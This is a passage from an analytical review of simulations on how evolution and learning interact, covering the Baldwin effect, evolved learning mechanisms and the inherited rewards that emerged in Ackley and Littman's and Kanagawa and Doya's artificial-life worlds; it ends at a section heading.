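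According to Downing, a more general trait could become inborn. A chess player's knowledge of openings depends on changes to the connections in regions such as the basal ganglia. No gene could store an opening, but a few genes might alter the concentration of a neurotransmitter across the whole region. A child with these genes would have a talent for remembering sequences of all kinds but would still have to learn chess. In this report's terms, a learned behavior would have led to an inherited learning bias.

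Downing also simulated a crude form of development. The genome held a short string of symbols and a set of rules for growing it into a longer one. The longer string had to match a target of 40 digits, with learnable positions open to guessing as before. For one random target, a solution from late in the run had 24 correct digits and a block of 16 learnable positions between them. The genome listed the correct digits almost one by one, while the rules only filled in the learnable block. Development helped evolution get started, but Downing found no sign that learned digits could become encoded in the growth rules. So the more indirectly genes control a brain, the less of what animals learn can become instinct, even if selection for instinct is strong.

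### Selection for performance after learning

In Hinton and Nowlan's model, a slow learner has lower fitness, so selection favors at least some inborn connections. Other experiments measure fitness only after organisms have learned, so incompetence at birth does not reduce it.

In *Relocating Nonlinearity*, Le (2026) evolved small computer programs that each turn several inputs into a single number. A standard learning procedure then uses this number to predict the right answer. The procedure starts afresh with every program, and the program's fitness depends on the procedure's prediction error. In one problem, the answer is yes if an even number of four particular inputs are on. A program could compute this directly, or it could count how many of the four are on and leave the procedure to learn that 0, 2 and 4 mean yes while 1 and 3 mean no.

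Over the generations, accuracy on this problem after learning rose to 100 percent, while the best program's accuracy on its own fell from 71 to 39 percent, which is worse than chance. Le compared 63 combinations of problem and learner. Learning contributed more as the population evolved in 44 of them. There were only four combinations in which evolved programs came to do unaided what learning had supplied, and three of those were ordinary evolved programs with no separate learner attached.

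Le explains this with Mayley's idea that learning shields genes from selection. Two programs may perform very differently on their own, but if the learner can complete both equally well, they get the same score, and selection can't favor the one that does better on its own.

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) obtained a similar result with neural networks and also measured how quickly the networks learned. In each generation, every network trains briefly on a task, and its performance afterward determines its chance of having offspring. Each child inherits the connection strengths its parent had before training, with small random changes.

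The first task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps, and networks were selected for how well they did this after training. After 2,000 generations, the evolved networks balanced the pole for about 5 steps before any training of their own, compared with about 7 for networks that had neither evolved nor trained, a difference well within chance. When Midler and Vazquez ran evolution without any lifetime training, the same kind of network balanced the pole for all 1,000 steps, so an inborn solution was available.

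The second task was to learn facts about living things, such as that a canary can grow, move, fly and sing. Here too the evolved networks were no better before training, and their initial errors stayed level or increased over 4,000 generations, but they became much easier to train. An unevolved network needed an average of 1,597 epochs, or passes through the data, to answer over 99 percent correctly, while one evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148. Ordinary networks first learn to separate plants from animals, then birds from fish, and only later individual species, whereas the late-generation networks learned all these distinctions at once.

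The journal *eLife* published the paper in August 2026 as a preprint with reviews, and its editors called the study useful but the evidence incomplete. One reviewer considered the method a rediscovery because earlier researchers, some of them using evolution, had searched for starting connections that make a network quick to train. The same reviewer suspected that the results depend heavily on the settings. Networks trained for 100 epochs in each generation, not far short of the 148 that networks in the last generation needed to master the task, and only the three best in each generation had offspring.

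The other reviewer questioned how much of the improvement came from selection, and asked for a comparison with a network that repeatedly trains a little and then undergoes random changes. That network would pass on trained connections, which Midler and Vazquez's method avoids. A better comparison would apply the random changes for 4,000 generations without selection. The connections began with strengths between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. If nothing limited it, this noise would accumulate to a standard deviation of about 0.63, roughly ten times that of the original strengths. Networks that start with very weak connections tend to learn slowly and in stages, so stronger connections alone might explain part of the faster learning and the missing stages. This makes the drop from 1,597 epochs to 148 weaker evidence about selection than it appears.

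Young animals, unlike these networks, can die of their mistakes. Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, represents childhood as a series of tasks, each of which carries a risk of death. An animal's chance of surviving childhood is the product of its chances at each task. In logarithms this becomes a sum,

$$\log F = \sum_n L(\theta_n)$$

where *θₙ* is the state of the animal's brain after *n* steps of learning and *L* is the logarithm of its chance of surviving a task in that state. Every stage of learning now counts toward fitness, including the first.

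In an invented example, one animal has mediocre instincts and survives each day with a probability of 0.98. Another is helpless for five days, with a daily survival probability of 0.9, and then becomes skilled, which raises it to 0.999. A test at the end of childhood would always favor the second animal. But if childhood lasts 20 days, 67 percent of the first kind survive it and only 58 percent of the second. If it lasts 50 days, the figures are 36 and 56 percent. Selection for fast learning can thus produce good instincts or good learners, depending on how dangerous ignorance is and how long the benefits of skill last. Parents who feed and protect their young would make helplessness less dangerous, which would favor the learner.

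Grimmer also objects that standard neural network training settles the question of innateness in advance, because an engineer decides that the network will learn and how. The same criticism applies to the experiments by Le and by Midler and Vazquez, in which every organism received a working learning procedure and evolution could shape only the procedure's starting point.

### Learning that stopped using the reward

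Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Breaching the Bottleneck*, let more of the learning mechanism evolve. They started from the idea that learning from reward is general but slow, because reward indicates how well an animal did but not what it should have done instead. An animal that inherits the right assumptions about its world can also learn from other information, much as rats associate sickness with a taste more readily than with a sound.

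Each agent in their simulation lives on a flat surface. In every trial it starts at the center, and a target appears at a distance of 1 in a random direction. The agent has ten steps to reach the target, then receives a reward of 1 minus the remaining distance. Its view is rotated by an angle that differs between lives but stays the same within each life, so a target that appears to be straight ahead might be behind it. The agent has to learn because no fixed rule for turning what it sees into movement can work in every life.

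The agent receives one reward per trial and cannot tell from a low reward which way it should have gone. It can get much better information by comparing the direction it moved with the direction the target then appeared to shift. In principle, a single step is enough to work out the rotation this way.

Arnold and colleagues gave the agents two ways to change the connections in their neural networks. The first was a standard reinforcement-learning procedure driven by the reward. The second used inherited circuits that used the activity in one part of the network to calculate new strengths for connections elsewhere. These circuits also controlled how far each connection moved toward its new strength. This control is called neuromodulation, after the chemicals that regulate learning in brains. The modulating circuits received information about what the agent saw and did, but not about the reward.

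In a run that Arnold and colleagues describe in detail, learning from reward appeared in generation 3. Neuromodulation began to assist it in generation 5, and from about generation 10 could produce some useful learning by itself. By about generation 100, switching off the reward-driven procedure made hardly any difference, and by generation 1,500 that procedure no longer changed the connections. All five runs followed a similar course.

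The final agents came within 0.1 of the target, on average, after five trials, and their performance leveled off after ten. An unevolved agent that learned only from reward took more than 3,000 trials, hence the reported 300-fold increase in speed. This comparison overstates the benefit of neuromodulation, because the slower agent had not evolved on the task. When Arnold and colleagues evolved reward-driven learners without neuromodulation, the learners' average reward reached about 0.7 within 50 trials. The agents that had stopped using the reward passed 0.9 within five trials.

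The agents' evolution still depended on the reward. In a population that could use only neuromodulation, fitness stayed near zero for all 1,500 generations. Useful neuromodulatory circuits are as hard to find by chance as Hinton and Nowlan's one useful network. Learning from reward gave the agents some success in every generation, and evolution could then gradually improve the learning process. Arnold and colleagues describe this as a variant of the Baldwin effect in which a way of learning, rather than a behavior, becomes inborn.

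The design is less like natural evolution because about half the mutations to the connections were "guided", meaning they used what the parent had learned. Some moved a child's starting connections toward the average of those its parent had acquired. Others trained the modulating circuits to reproduce the parent's final behavior sooner. Children therefore inherited the results of learning, which the Baldwin effect excludes, and Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically implausible. The experiment shows that selection can favor learning without reward once it exists, but not that unguided mutation would have produced it.

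The other feature is that the modulating circuits had no access to the reward. Evolution could keep a slow learning procedure that used the reward or replace it with a flexible one that did not, but it could not build one that was flexible and also used the reward. If the circuits had received the reward as an input, they might have kept using it, at least as a check.

Even so, the agents all still approached the target. Agents had originally learned to do this from the reward, but the final agents inherited the tendency and had to learn only how to move. If the target became harmful and reaching it brought a negative reward, an agent that learned from reward would come to avoid it. The final agents would presumably learn the rotation in a few trials and head straight for the target, because their learning did not depend on whether reaching it was good or bad. Arnold and colleagues did not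 test this. If it is right, learning machinery without a reward can share the main weakness of inherited behavior, even in an agent that has to learn how to act.

### Consequences for the learning claim and the reward claim

Where learning does little harm to fitness, the simulations strongly support the claim that selection mostly builds learning mechanisms. The pole-balancing networks come closest to a fair test, because the task never changed and the same networks could have evolved to perform it from birth, yet they still had to learn it. The support is weaker where ignorance lowers fitness or a skill is hard to learn. In the experiment with human participants, selection on their simulated genes made exactly those parts of a task inborn. Selection in most of these experiments is also more accurately described as preparing organisms for a learning procedure than as building one. Arnold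 and colleagues' modulating circuits are the main exception.

This evidence gives much less support to the claim that inherited rewards steer learning, because Hinton and Nowlan, Le, and Midler and Vazquez all supplied the measure of success themselves. Arnold and colleagues provide a counterexample to the stronger claim that rewards must steer learning. Their agents stopped needing a reward in a world where the right goal was the same in every life and only the means varied. This leaves open whether animals could do without a signal that distinguishes useful goals from harmful ones if those goals also varied, as when the same food nourishes in one life and poisons in another, and whether selection would create such a signal. David Ackley and Michael Littman could address the second question in the early 1990s because they let the signal itself evolve.

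## Simulations in which both behavior and reward are inherited

In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991), Ackley and Littman gave every simulated animal two inherited neural networks. One controlled the animal's movements and changed with experience. The other rated the animal's situation and stayed the same for life. Selection could therefore make newborns walk toward food, or it could make them like being near food, so that they learned to walk toward it. Because both networks could evolve, this design is the most direct test of whether selection installs values or behaviors.

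### Two networks in one genome

Mitchell describes the simulation in detail in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*. Its world is a grid with plants to eat, predators, and places to hide. At each time step, every agent moves to one of the four neighboring squares. Agents must eat to keep up their energy, and they die if it runs too low or a predator catches them. An agent with enough energy reproduces, either by copying its own genome with a few mutations or by combining genomes with a neighbor. Hinton and Nowlan calculated a fitness score for each organism, but Ackley and Littman did not need one because agents that ate well and stayed alive left more descendants.

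Both networks receive the same information, including what the agent can see and how much energy it has. The evaluation network turns this into a single number that rates how good the situation is. The action network has two outputs that together encode a direction. The genome consists of 336 bits, four for each of 84 connection strengths. These strengths are permanent in the evaluation network but are only the starting point for learning in the action network. Offspring inherit the original strengths rather than the learned ones.

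An agent learns by comparing each moment with the one before. If $x_t$ is what it senses at time step $t$, and $E(x_t)$ is the evaluation network's rating of that situation, the reward is

$$r_t = E(x_t) - E(x_{t-1})$$

A positive reward makes the agent more likely to repeat its last move in similar situations, and a negative one makes it less likely. The agent then uses the updated action network to choose its next move. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), who rebuilt the simulation in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, report that the original also included a form of mental rehearsal. With rehearsal, a single experience can change behavior considerably. After a good move, the agent repeats the update up to 20 times, stopping once its network produces the same move again. After a bad move, it repeats the update until the network produces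 a different one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's evaluation network rates a plant four squares away at 0.5 and a plant three squares away at 0.6. A step toward the plant earns a reward of 0.1, so the agent learns to approach plants even if its genes gave it no tendency to do so. But eating the plant removes it from view, which may lower the rating, so an agent that valued only the sight of plants could learn to stop short of eating them. To learn to eat, the agent must also value having plenty of energy, so even a simple behavior such as feeding can depend on a combination of inherited preferences.

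### Learning without evolution

Ackley and Littman compared five kinds of population. Agents in the first both evolved and learned, those in the second only evolved, and those in the third only learned. Agents in the fourth had random networks that never changed, and those in the fifth wandered at random. Ackley and Littman ran each kind 100 times and recorded how long the population took to die out, up to a limit of a million time steps.

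Populations that evolved and learned lasted longest, but those that only learned came close. Populations that only evolved did little better than those with fixed random networks, and both did considerably worse than those that wandered at random. About 60 percent of the populations that only evolved were extinct by step 1,500.

The success of learning alone is surprising because these agents had random evaluation networks that selection had never improved. Ackley and Littman explain it by arguing that "it is easier to generate a good evaluation function than a good action function." A few agents in the first generation happened to have evaluation networks that favored useful things, and they learned to act accordingly. One such agent could determine how long a whole run lasted. According to Mitchell, agents in the learning-only populations did not reproduce, so each population lasted as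 long as its longest-lived member.

A rough calculation supports this explanation. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's networks have 28 inputs, which fits Mitchell's total of 84 connections if 28 lead to the evaluation network's one output and 56 to the action network's two. An agent needs five connections with the right sign to like plants in all four directions and also like having energy. If the signs are random, the chance of this is 1 in 32. The agent needs eight connections with the right sign, two for each direction, to walk toward plants in all four directions, and the chance of that is 1 in 256. About three of 100 random agents would therefore have the useful tastes, but most groups of that size would contain no agent with the useful behavior. The calculation ignores the size of the connections and everything else an agent senses, including predators. It also assumes, as Ackley and Littman's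 design does, that agents already have a learning procedure, without which a taste for plants would be useless.

A population's lifetime is also an imperfect measure of what selection favors, because selection among individuals can favor genes that make the whole population less likely to survive. Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control* reports that Ackley edited the genes of some well-adapted agents so that they could use resources they had been neglecting. The edited agents did better individually than any before them, but their populations were always smaller, and Ackley doubted that these populations would last more than 300 generations.

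### The 2026 reimplementation

Ackley and Littman's comparison is hard to check. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo point out that the original paper gives few of the simulation's settings, leaves out the learning rates, and includes no code, confidence intervals or statistical tests. They therefore had to choose many settings themselves. They ran 4,000 trials of each strategy and stopped every trial at 2,000 steps. The table gives their results for agents with neural networks.

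| Strategy | Mean survival of the population, in steps | Trials still running at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 12% |
| Learning alone | 1,015 | 9% |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 3% |
| Random walkers | 864 | 3% |
| Evolution alone | 837 | 2% |

Evolution and learning together added 170 steps to what fixed random networks achieved. Learning alone added 109, or 64 percent of that gain. When the baseline is random walkers instead, learning alone supplied 71 percent. Learning therefore produced most of the benefit without selection having improved the inherited evaluation. This supports the claim that learning is valuable much more than the claim that selection builds the rewards that guide learning.

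Adding evolution to learning gained another 61 steps, far more than chance would explain with this many trials. The gain could have come from changes in either network. Evolution without learning did 69 steps worse than no evolution at all, which suggests that the learners improved because their evaluation networks were better. But the action network's starting connections may also have helped, since connections that are no use on their own can still make an agent easier to train, as Midler and Vazquez found with pole-balancing. Testing two more strategies with learning would help to settle this, one in which only the evaluation network evolves and one in which only the action network does.

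The limit of 2,000 steps is a more serious problem. *Out of Control* mentions successful individuals in Ackley's world that lived for 25,000 steps, more than ten times the length of a trial in the reimplementation. Evolution had very little time to improve either network. The limit also makes the most successful strategies look worse than they were, because more of their populations were still alive when the trials stopped. The advantage of combining evolution with learning would probably grow in longer trials.

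The strategies also ranked differently, with random walkers doing better than fixed networks in Ackley and Littman's runs but worse in the new ones. Because so many of the original settings are unknown, there is no way to tell whether this difference comes from the settings, the time limit or chance in the original runs. In both studies, though, evolution with learning did best, learning alone came second, and evolution alone did poorly.

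Even the weakness of evolution alone depends on how the genome encodes behavior. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also tested agents that used short lists of if-then rules instead of neural networks. These agents lasted 1,277 steps with evolution and learning, 1,149 with learning alone and 1,013 with evolution alone. Evolution alone did as well with rules as learning alone did with neural networks. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo did not test fixed random rules, so much of this performance may come from using rules at all rather than from evolving them. Still, the result suggests that Ackley and Littman's remark about evaluation and action functions may be true of their networks but not in general.

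### Networks that teach themselves

*Evolving Self-Taught Neural Networks* (Le, 2019) provides a second example of an inherited network that trains another. Twenty agents compete for 50 pieces of food in a continuous square world whose opposite edges connect. Each agent senses only whether food is close by on its left, in front or on its right, then turns left, turns right or moves straight ahead. An "action module" makes this choice, and a "reinforcement module" of the same size receives the same inputs and produces its own three outputs. At each step, learning adjusts the action module so that its outputs move closer to those of the reinforcement module, which stays fixed for life. Selection favors the agents that eat most, and offspring inherit the starting connections of both modules.

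Le ran this for 100 generations of 5,000 steps each, repeated it 30 times, and compared it with evolution alone and with self-teaching alone, in which every generation began with new random networks. On an easy map, where agents began life facing the food, those that evolved and taught themselves ate about 40 more pieces than those that only evolved. On a harder map, agents that only evolved ate no food, while agents that did both still found some. Self-teaching alone did worse than the combination on both maps and no better than evolution alone on the easy one.

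Learning succeeded on the harder map, where no network that stayed the same for life could have found the food. An agent that sees no food always receives the same inputs, so without learning it always makes the same move. If it goes straight ahead, it travels horizontally forever and never reaches the food, which is much lower on the map. If it turns, it goes around in a small circle. Agents that did not learn therefore all had the same fitness, and selection could not begin. Learning changed the agents' connections during life, so an agent could turn for a while and then set off in a new direction. Le also attributes the success to changes in movement that brought some agents to the food by luck. Almost any change in behavior during life might have worked, including random changes unrelated to reward.

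The easy map is a fairer comparison, because a fixed network could succeed there. But the reinforcement module's outputs specify what the action module should do in each situation, so the module is not a reward in the sense of a signal that scores situations. An agent that learned perfectly would behave just as the reinforcement module prescribed at birth. In effect, each genome encodes two behaviors, and learning gradually replaces the action module's initial behavior with the one the reinforcement module prescribes.

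This could explain why self-teaching alone was unimpressive in Le's simulation, while learning alone did so well in Ackley and Littman's. A random evaluation network has a reasonable chance of rating food as good, but a random instructor has to get the whole behavior right, which is no easier than for a random action module. Le's experiment therefore shows that evolution and learning can work well together, but it is weak evidence about inherited rewards. Le did not measure each generation's performance at birth, so the experiment cannot show whether learned behavior became inborn.

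### How inherited behavior took over

Ackley and Littman did look for such a change, in one long-lived population that they ran well past the usual limit. Mitchell says this run lasted almost nine million generations, but probably means time steps, the unit Mitchell uses in the same account to date events during the run.

Ackley and Littman used a method from molecular biology. Mutations occur equally often in all parts of a genome, but harmful ones tend to disappear along with the individuals that carry them, so the parts that matter most for survival should change most slowly. The researchers tracked genes that affected how agents rated food and genes that affected how agents moved in response to it. For comparison, they also tracked genes with no function, which changed fastest, as expected.

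During the first 600,000 steps, the evaluation genes changed most slowly. Agents had to learn to approach food, and those born without a liking for it would not have learned to. After that, the action genes changed most slowly, and the evaluation genes varied more. By then, agents inherited a tendency to approach food, so a liking for it mattered less. Ackley and Littman interpret this as the Baldwin effect, with learning keeping the population alive until the behavior became inborn.

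If the run lasted nine million steps, the phase in which selection mainly preserved the reward took up only about the first 7 percent. The reimplementation's trials stopped at 2,000 steps, one three-hundredth of the length of that phase, so they could not have shown inherited behavior taking over. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo suggest longer simulations as future work for this reason.

Ackley and Littman also describe an effect they call shielding. As Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo explain it, a good inherited action network protects a badly adapted learning system from selection. If young agents already walk toward plants, those whose evaluation network rates plants as neither good nor bad eat just as well as the rest. Mutations that spoil the evaluation network can then accumulate. This is the reverse of what happened in the simulations with a fixed learning signal, where learning hid differences in inborn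 behavior from selection.

This protection can only be partial. An agent that is born approaching plants but dislikes being near them gets a negative reward each time it approaches, so it gradually learns to stay away. Shielding works only if the agent eats and reproduces before learning ruins its behavior. A badly chosen reward can do serious damage, as Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) found in a simulation where agents decided when to mate. When rewarded according to their energy, the agents learned to lose interest in mating. Adding a reward for mating itself, which the researchers compare to an orgasm, solved the problem. Ackley and Littman's agents did not face this danger because their only choice was where to move.

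The long-lived population did eventually die out, and shielding may well have contributed. Early in the run, an agent with faulty inborn feeding behavior could correct it by learning, because its evaluation genes rated food as good. Once those genes had deteriorated, learning might fail to correct the fault or even make it worse. The population could still thrive for a long time, but learning no longer protected it against harmful mutations in the action genes or against changes that called for new behavior. Bad luck, such as a local shortage of plants, would then be more dangerous.

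This is the best simulation evidence that inherited behavior can replace an inherited reward, but it comes from a single run. Ackley and Littman chose that run because its population had survived, and others might have developed differently. The analysis Mitchell describes also covers only food. In their survey *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (1993), Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analyzed the effect or determined how strong it was. Slowly changing action genes show that selection preserved inborn behavior, but they don't show how much of an adult's skill was inborn. Blocking learning in agents from different points in the run would test this more directly.

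### Reward first, behavior later

The change from reward to behavior makes sense because the trait that evolves first may not be the one that works best in the end. A taste for food was more likely to arise by chance than the ability to reach it, so the reward became important first. But learning has drawbacks, and moving toward plants worked in every lifetime, so the inborn behavior had the advantage once it appeared, as in the formal models.

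Evolution may therefore install values at one stage and behaviors at a later one, rather than only one or the other. A researcher who examined this population's genes for food after 300,000 steps would have concluded that selection mainly preserved values, but the same method would have pointed to behaviors after three million steps. By the test set out at the beginning, the later stage counts against the claim that inherited rewards steer learning, at least for feeding in a stable world. It does not show that rewards were unimportant, since the population might never have reached that stage without them.

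Two features of the design make this order more likely than it would be in nature. The first is the ready-made learning procedure, which let agents learn from a useful taste as soon as it appeared. In a species that learned poorly, simple inborn behaviors could easily have come first.

The second is the close match between what learning changes and what mutation changes. Nolfi and Floreano describe experiments in which Mayley varied this match and the fitness penalty for learning. Learned traits became inborn more readily when the penalty was high and when small genetic changes altered the organism in much the same way as learning did. In Ackley and Littman's simulation, learning and mutation both adjust the strengths of the action network's connections, so a mutation can easily reproduce part of what an agent learns. Mitchell considers this simulation a more convincing demonstration of the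 Baldwin effect than Hinton and Nowlan's, because its genes specify connections and behavior emerges from how the connections work together. This is an improvement, but Downing's objection that real brains have no gene for each connection still applies. If genes specified connections less directly, the stage in which animals rely on reward could last much longer, perhaps indefinitely.

The stability of the world should matter too, and experimenters could test this by reversing the agents' controls, so that the output for north moved an agent south. Agents from the early stage would walk away from plants at first, but their ratings would fall and they would learn to use the new controls. Agents from the late stage would make the same mistake, but those that had lost the taste for plants would have no reason to correct it. If the controls reversed every few lifetimes, no fixed behavior would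 work for long, and selection should preserve the taste for plants.

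## Simulations in which only the reward is inherited

In Ackley and Littman's world, inborn behavior eventually replaced an inherited liking for food. Yuji Kanagawa and Kenji Doya, of the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, built worlds where this cannot happen, because the agents inherit a reward but no behavior. Every newborn has to learn how to feed and avoid danger. The whole inheritance is a few numbers, so a researcher can see exactly which rewards selection has favored and compare them with what the agents need.

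### Energy decides who reproduces

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) describes a simulation of round agents in a flat, walled world containing food. An agent moves by pushing on the left and right sides of its body, and it can see what is in front of it. Each item of food gives one unit of energy. An agent uses a thousandth of a unit per time step to stay alive, and about three thousandths in total when pushing as hard as it can. Hungry and old agents are more likely to die, and agents with plenty of energy are more likely to reproduce. As in Ackley and Littman's simulation, there is no fitness score.

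Agents reproduce asexually. A child starts life near its parent, with 40 percent of the parent's energy and a slightly altered copy of its reward weights, the numbers that set how rewarding or unpleasant each thing is. The neural network that controls the child's movements starts with random connections, so the child inherits none of what its parent learned. Every 1,024 steps, a standard reinforcement-learning procedure adjusts the network to obtain more reward.

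This first version had weights only for food and movement. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, added predators that learn and evolve in the same way. An agent's reward at each step is then

$$r = w_{\text{eat}}\,n \;+\; 0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,\frac{\lVert f\rVert}{F} \;+\; 0.1\,w_{\text{prey}}\,s_{\text{prey}} \;+\; 0.1\,w_{\text{pred}}\,s_{\text{pred}}$$

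Here *n* is the number of food items the agent eats in that step, or the number of prey if it is a predator. ‖*f*‖ is how hard it pushes, and *F* is the hardest it could push. *s*<sub>prey</sub> is the closeness of the nearest prey in view, from 0 when the agent sees none to 1 when it touches one, and *s*<sub>pred</sub> is the same for predators. The four *w*s are the inherited weights, which can be positive or negative and are the only things that evolve.

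Suppose a prey animal has a weight of 10 on eating and −20 on seeing predators. It gets 10 for each item of food and loses 1 for each step in which it sees a predator at a closeness of 0.5, so ten steps at that distance cancel out one item of food. Prey can see only what is in front of them, so an animal that turned its back and stayed where it was would avoid the penalty while still being in danger.

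The formula has no term for energy, survival or offspring, so any reward that evolved here had to be a proxy. Singh and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that proxies can outperform fitness itself, because the rewards they compared included some based on fitness. Kanagawa and Doya's simulations instead show which proxies emerge through mutation and selection.

### Food and movement

The 2024 experiments began with five runs of the same world that differed only in their random numbers. Each lasted 10.24 million steps, long enough for 300 to 400 generations of a population of about 140 agents. All weights started close to zero. The weight on food became positive in every run, and by the end it was above 4 in most agents.

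Kanagawa and Doya expected the weight on movement to become negative, like fatigue, because moving uses energy. It became slightly negative in three runs but strongly positive in the other two. Agents in those two runs found exertion rewarding even when it brought them no food.

Their explanation is that a reward for movement helps the young. A newborn moves at random and may go a long time without eating, so a reward for food gives it almost nothing to learn from. A reward for movement takes effect at once, and an agent that keeps moving is more likely to find food. This is plausible given that the average agent lived for 6,310 steps, long enough for about six adjustments to its network, and ate only about six items of food. Those that reproduced must have lived much longer, since a generation lasted roughly 30,000 steps, but they first had to survive the same early period. Kanagawa and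 Doya also point out that a reward for movement could hinder an agent that has already learned to forage, and they suggest letting rewards change between childhood and adulthood.

Chance may partly explain the two outcomes. Agents alive at the end of a run are relatives, so thousands of them sharing a preference count as little more than one observation. Most mutations in this simulation were small, but a few were very large, and one lucky lineage could have spread a large mutation through the whole population.

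Kanagawa and Doya then varied the food supply. When food was much denser, the weight on food stayed small and the weight on movement showed no clear trend. They attribute this to weak selection, since almost any agent could find enough to eat. But agents in that world also lived 19 times as long on average, so the same number of steps would contain far fewer generations. When food clustered in the center of the world, hardly any reward evolved, perhaps because being born near the food mattered more than what an agent found rewarding.

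When the food cluster kept moving from corner to corner, a positive weight on food evolved again, and the weight on movement was mostly negative in all five runs. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that moving the food makes learning more important and leads to rewards that save energy. The formal models also predict that change between lifetimes favors learning. The evidence about the movement weight is weak, however, because an increase from three negative runs out of five to five out of five could easily be chance.

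Further experiments included poor food, which supplied only a little energy, and poisonous food. Agents could tell the foods apart by sight. The weight on nourishing food became strongly positive, as before. The weight on poor food ended up anywhere from negative to positive. A negative weight could help if it made agents look for better food instead of wasting time on poor food. The weight on poison was positive in most runs, even though agents lost energy by eating it.

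This probably reflects weak selection against a taste for poison more than any advantage in having one. The world could hold three times as much normal food as poison. An agent that ate the two in that ratio would gain three units of energy for roughly every half unit it lost, so it could live well without learning to tell them apart. Kanagawa and Doya likewise conclude that selection kept the most important reward stable and let the others vary.

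### Fear, company and attraction to predators

An animal cannot learn from an attack that kills it, but fear can penalize it for being close to a predator before any attack. In the predator simulations, fear is a negative weight on seeing predators. Up to 450 prey share the world with up to 50 predators, which are 1.4 times as wide and can eat only prey. A predator gains 60 percent of the energy its victim had. It needs about ten times as much energy as a prey animal to reproduce, so predators evolve more slowly. In runs of 10.24 million steps, prey went through 473 to 501 generations and predators through 47 to 59.

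Under the default settings, the weight on eating became positive for both species in all five runs. Prey evolved fear of predators in three of them. In the other two, most prey evolved a positive weight on seeing predators, so their inherited reward encouraged them to approach predators. The prey in these two runs also evolved a strong liking for the sight of other prey.

Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups had replaced individual avoidance as a defense. That would explain why fear might disappear, but not why attraction would take its place. An earlier version of their paper suggests that the attraction may arise because predators chase prey and can therefore lead other prey to food. In that version, predators ate only about 1 percent of the prey, so even a modest gain in food might have been worth the risk.

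One of the fearful runs contained both strategies. The reconstructed family tree of its prey split into two branches after about 5 million steps. Most members of one branch found the sight of predators rewarding, and they lived in larger groups. Members of the other branch disliked seeing both predators and other prey, spent more time alone, and reacted more strongly when a predator was near. The fearful branch became the larger one between 8 and 9 million steps. Similar branches formed in the two runs where attraction to predators prevailed.

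The measure of how prey reacted to predators is crude. It records only the size of the difference between an animal's pushes on its left and right sides, so turning toward a predator counts the same as turning away. The differences in grouping are clearer evidence that the two branches behaved differently.

Asexual reproduction probably helped both strategies last. Each child received all its weights from one parent, so weights that worked well together stayed together. If the two branches had interbred, some offspring would have inherited an attraction to predators from one parent and a dislike of company from the other, leaving them without either defense.

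Selection can thus produce opposite rewards from the same starting conditions. The selection pressure did not strictly stay the same, however, because part of the pressure on each animal came from the others. A liking for company helps a newborn whose neighbors already form groups, but is of little use among loners. Small accidents early in a run may therefore affect which combination of rewards later does well.

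The rewards that predators evolved also depended on those of the prey. In most runs, predators evolved a liking for the sight of prey. The weight on this reward stayed near zero in the two runs where prey were drawn to predators, perhaps because predators had less need to seek out prey that came to them. Abrantes and colleagues expected this kind of dependence when several learners evolve together. Predators also usually evolved a liking for the sight of other predators. Following a competitor could lead them to prey, although they gained nothing from its company in itself.

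### When hunting is easier

Kanagawa and Doya also varied the width of the predators' mouths, which determines how directly a predator has to face its prey to catch it. Wider mouths led to stronger fear in prey and a stronger attraction to other prey. A smaller food supply had little effect on fear but weakened the attraction to other prey, as one would expect when prey compete for food.

Among predators with the widest mouths, the inherited reward's weight on eating became negative, so they were penalized for every catch even though they lived entirely on prey. A wide mouth may have let a predator catch prey simply by staying close to them, without needing a reward for the catch itself. Anyone who inferred these predators' diet from the sign of the weight on eating would get it wrong.

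The effect of better hunters on fear is less straightforward than the results for mouth width suggest. In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers also tested predators whose reward weights stayed near zero in every generation, so they never became good hunters. Fear became more common in prey than with evolving predators, and most prey came to dislike each other's company. Fear is useful only if the animal can get away. Prey may therefore evolve more of it when predators become either more dangerous or easier to escape.

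### Attraction to harmful pits

In another experiment, stationary pits replaced the predators. An agent that fell into one lost 10 units of energy, whereas prey in the main simulation were expected to carry only 10 to 20. The agents could see the pits, and a weight on seeing them could evolve just as the weight on seeing predators did. In all five runs that Kanagawa and Doya reported, this weight became positive, which means selection made the sight of pits attractive rather than frightening.

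The earlier version of the paper explains how this could happen. Agents crowded into the areas without pits and ate most of the food there, so uneaten food built up around the pits, and the sight of a pit became a reliable sign of food. More than 80 percent of deaths in that version came from falling into pits, but agents that liked pits more still had more offspring.

Kanagawa and Doya conclude that predators that actively hunt probably played an important part in the evolution of fear. This may be true, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hunting. Besides staying still, pits don't always kill their victims, and they have leftover food around them. Keeping food away from the pits would test whether agents can evolve a fear of a stationary danger when they have nothing to gain by approaching it.

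The reward formula is also partly responsible. The reward for seeing a pit rises or falls steadily as the agent gets closer, so no agent could inherit both a liking for the area around a pit and a dislike of its edge. The formula also doesn't include pain. Falling in drains an agent's energy but produces no negative reward, so the agent gets no direct signal that the fall was bad. An animal that felt pain could be drawn to the food and still learn to keep out of the pit.

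These results also leave out populations that died out. Kanagawa and Doya ran the pit experiment seven times and excluded two runs because of extinction. In a setting with extra food, they kept only five of 13 runs. The evolved rewards they describe come from surviving populations, which may make selection look better at producing workable rewards than it was.

### Rewards that mothers revise

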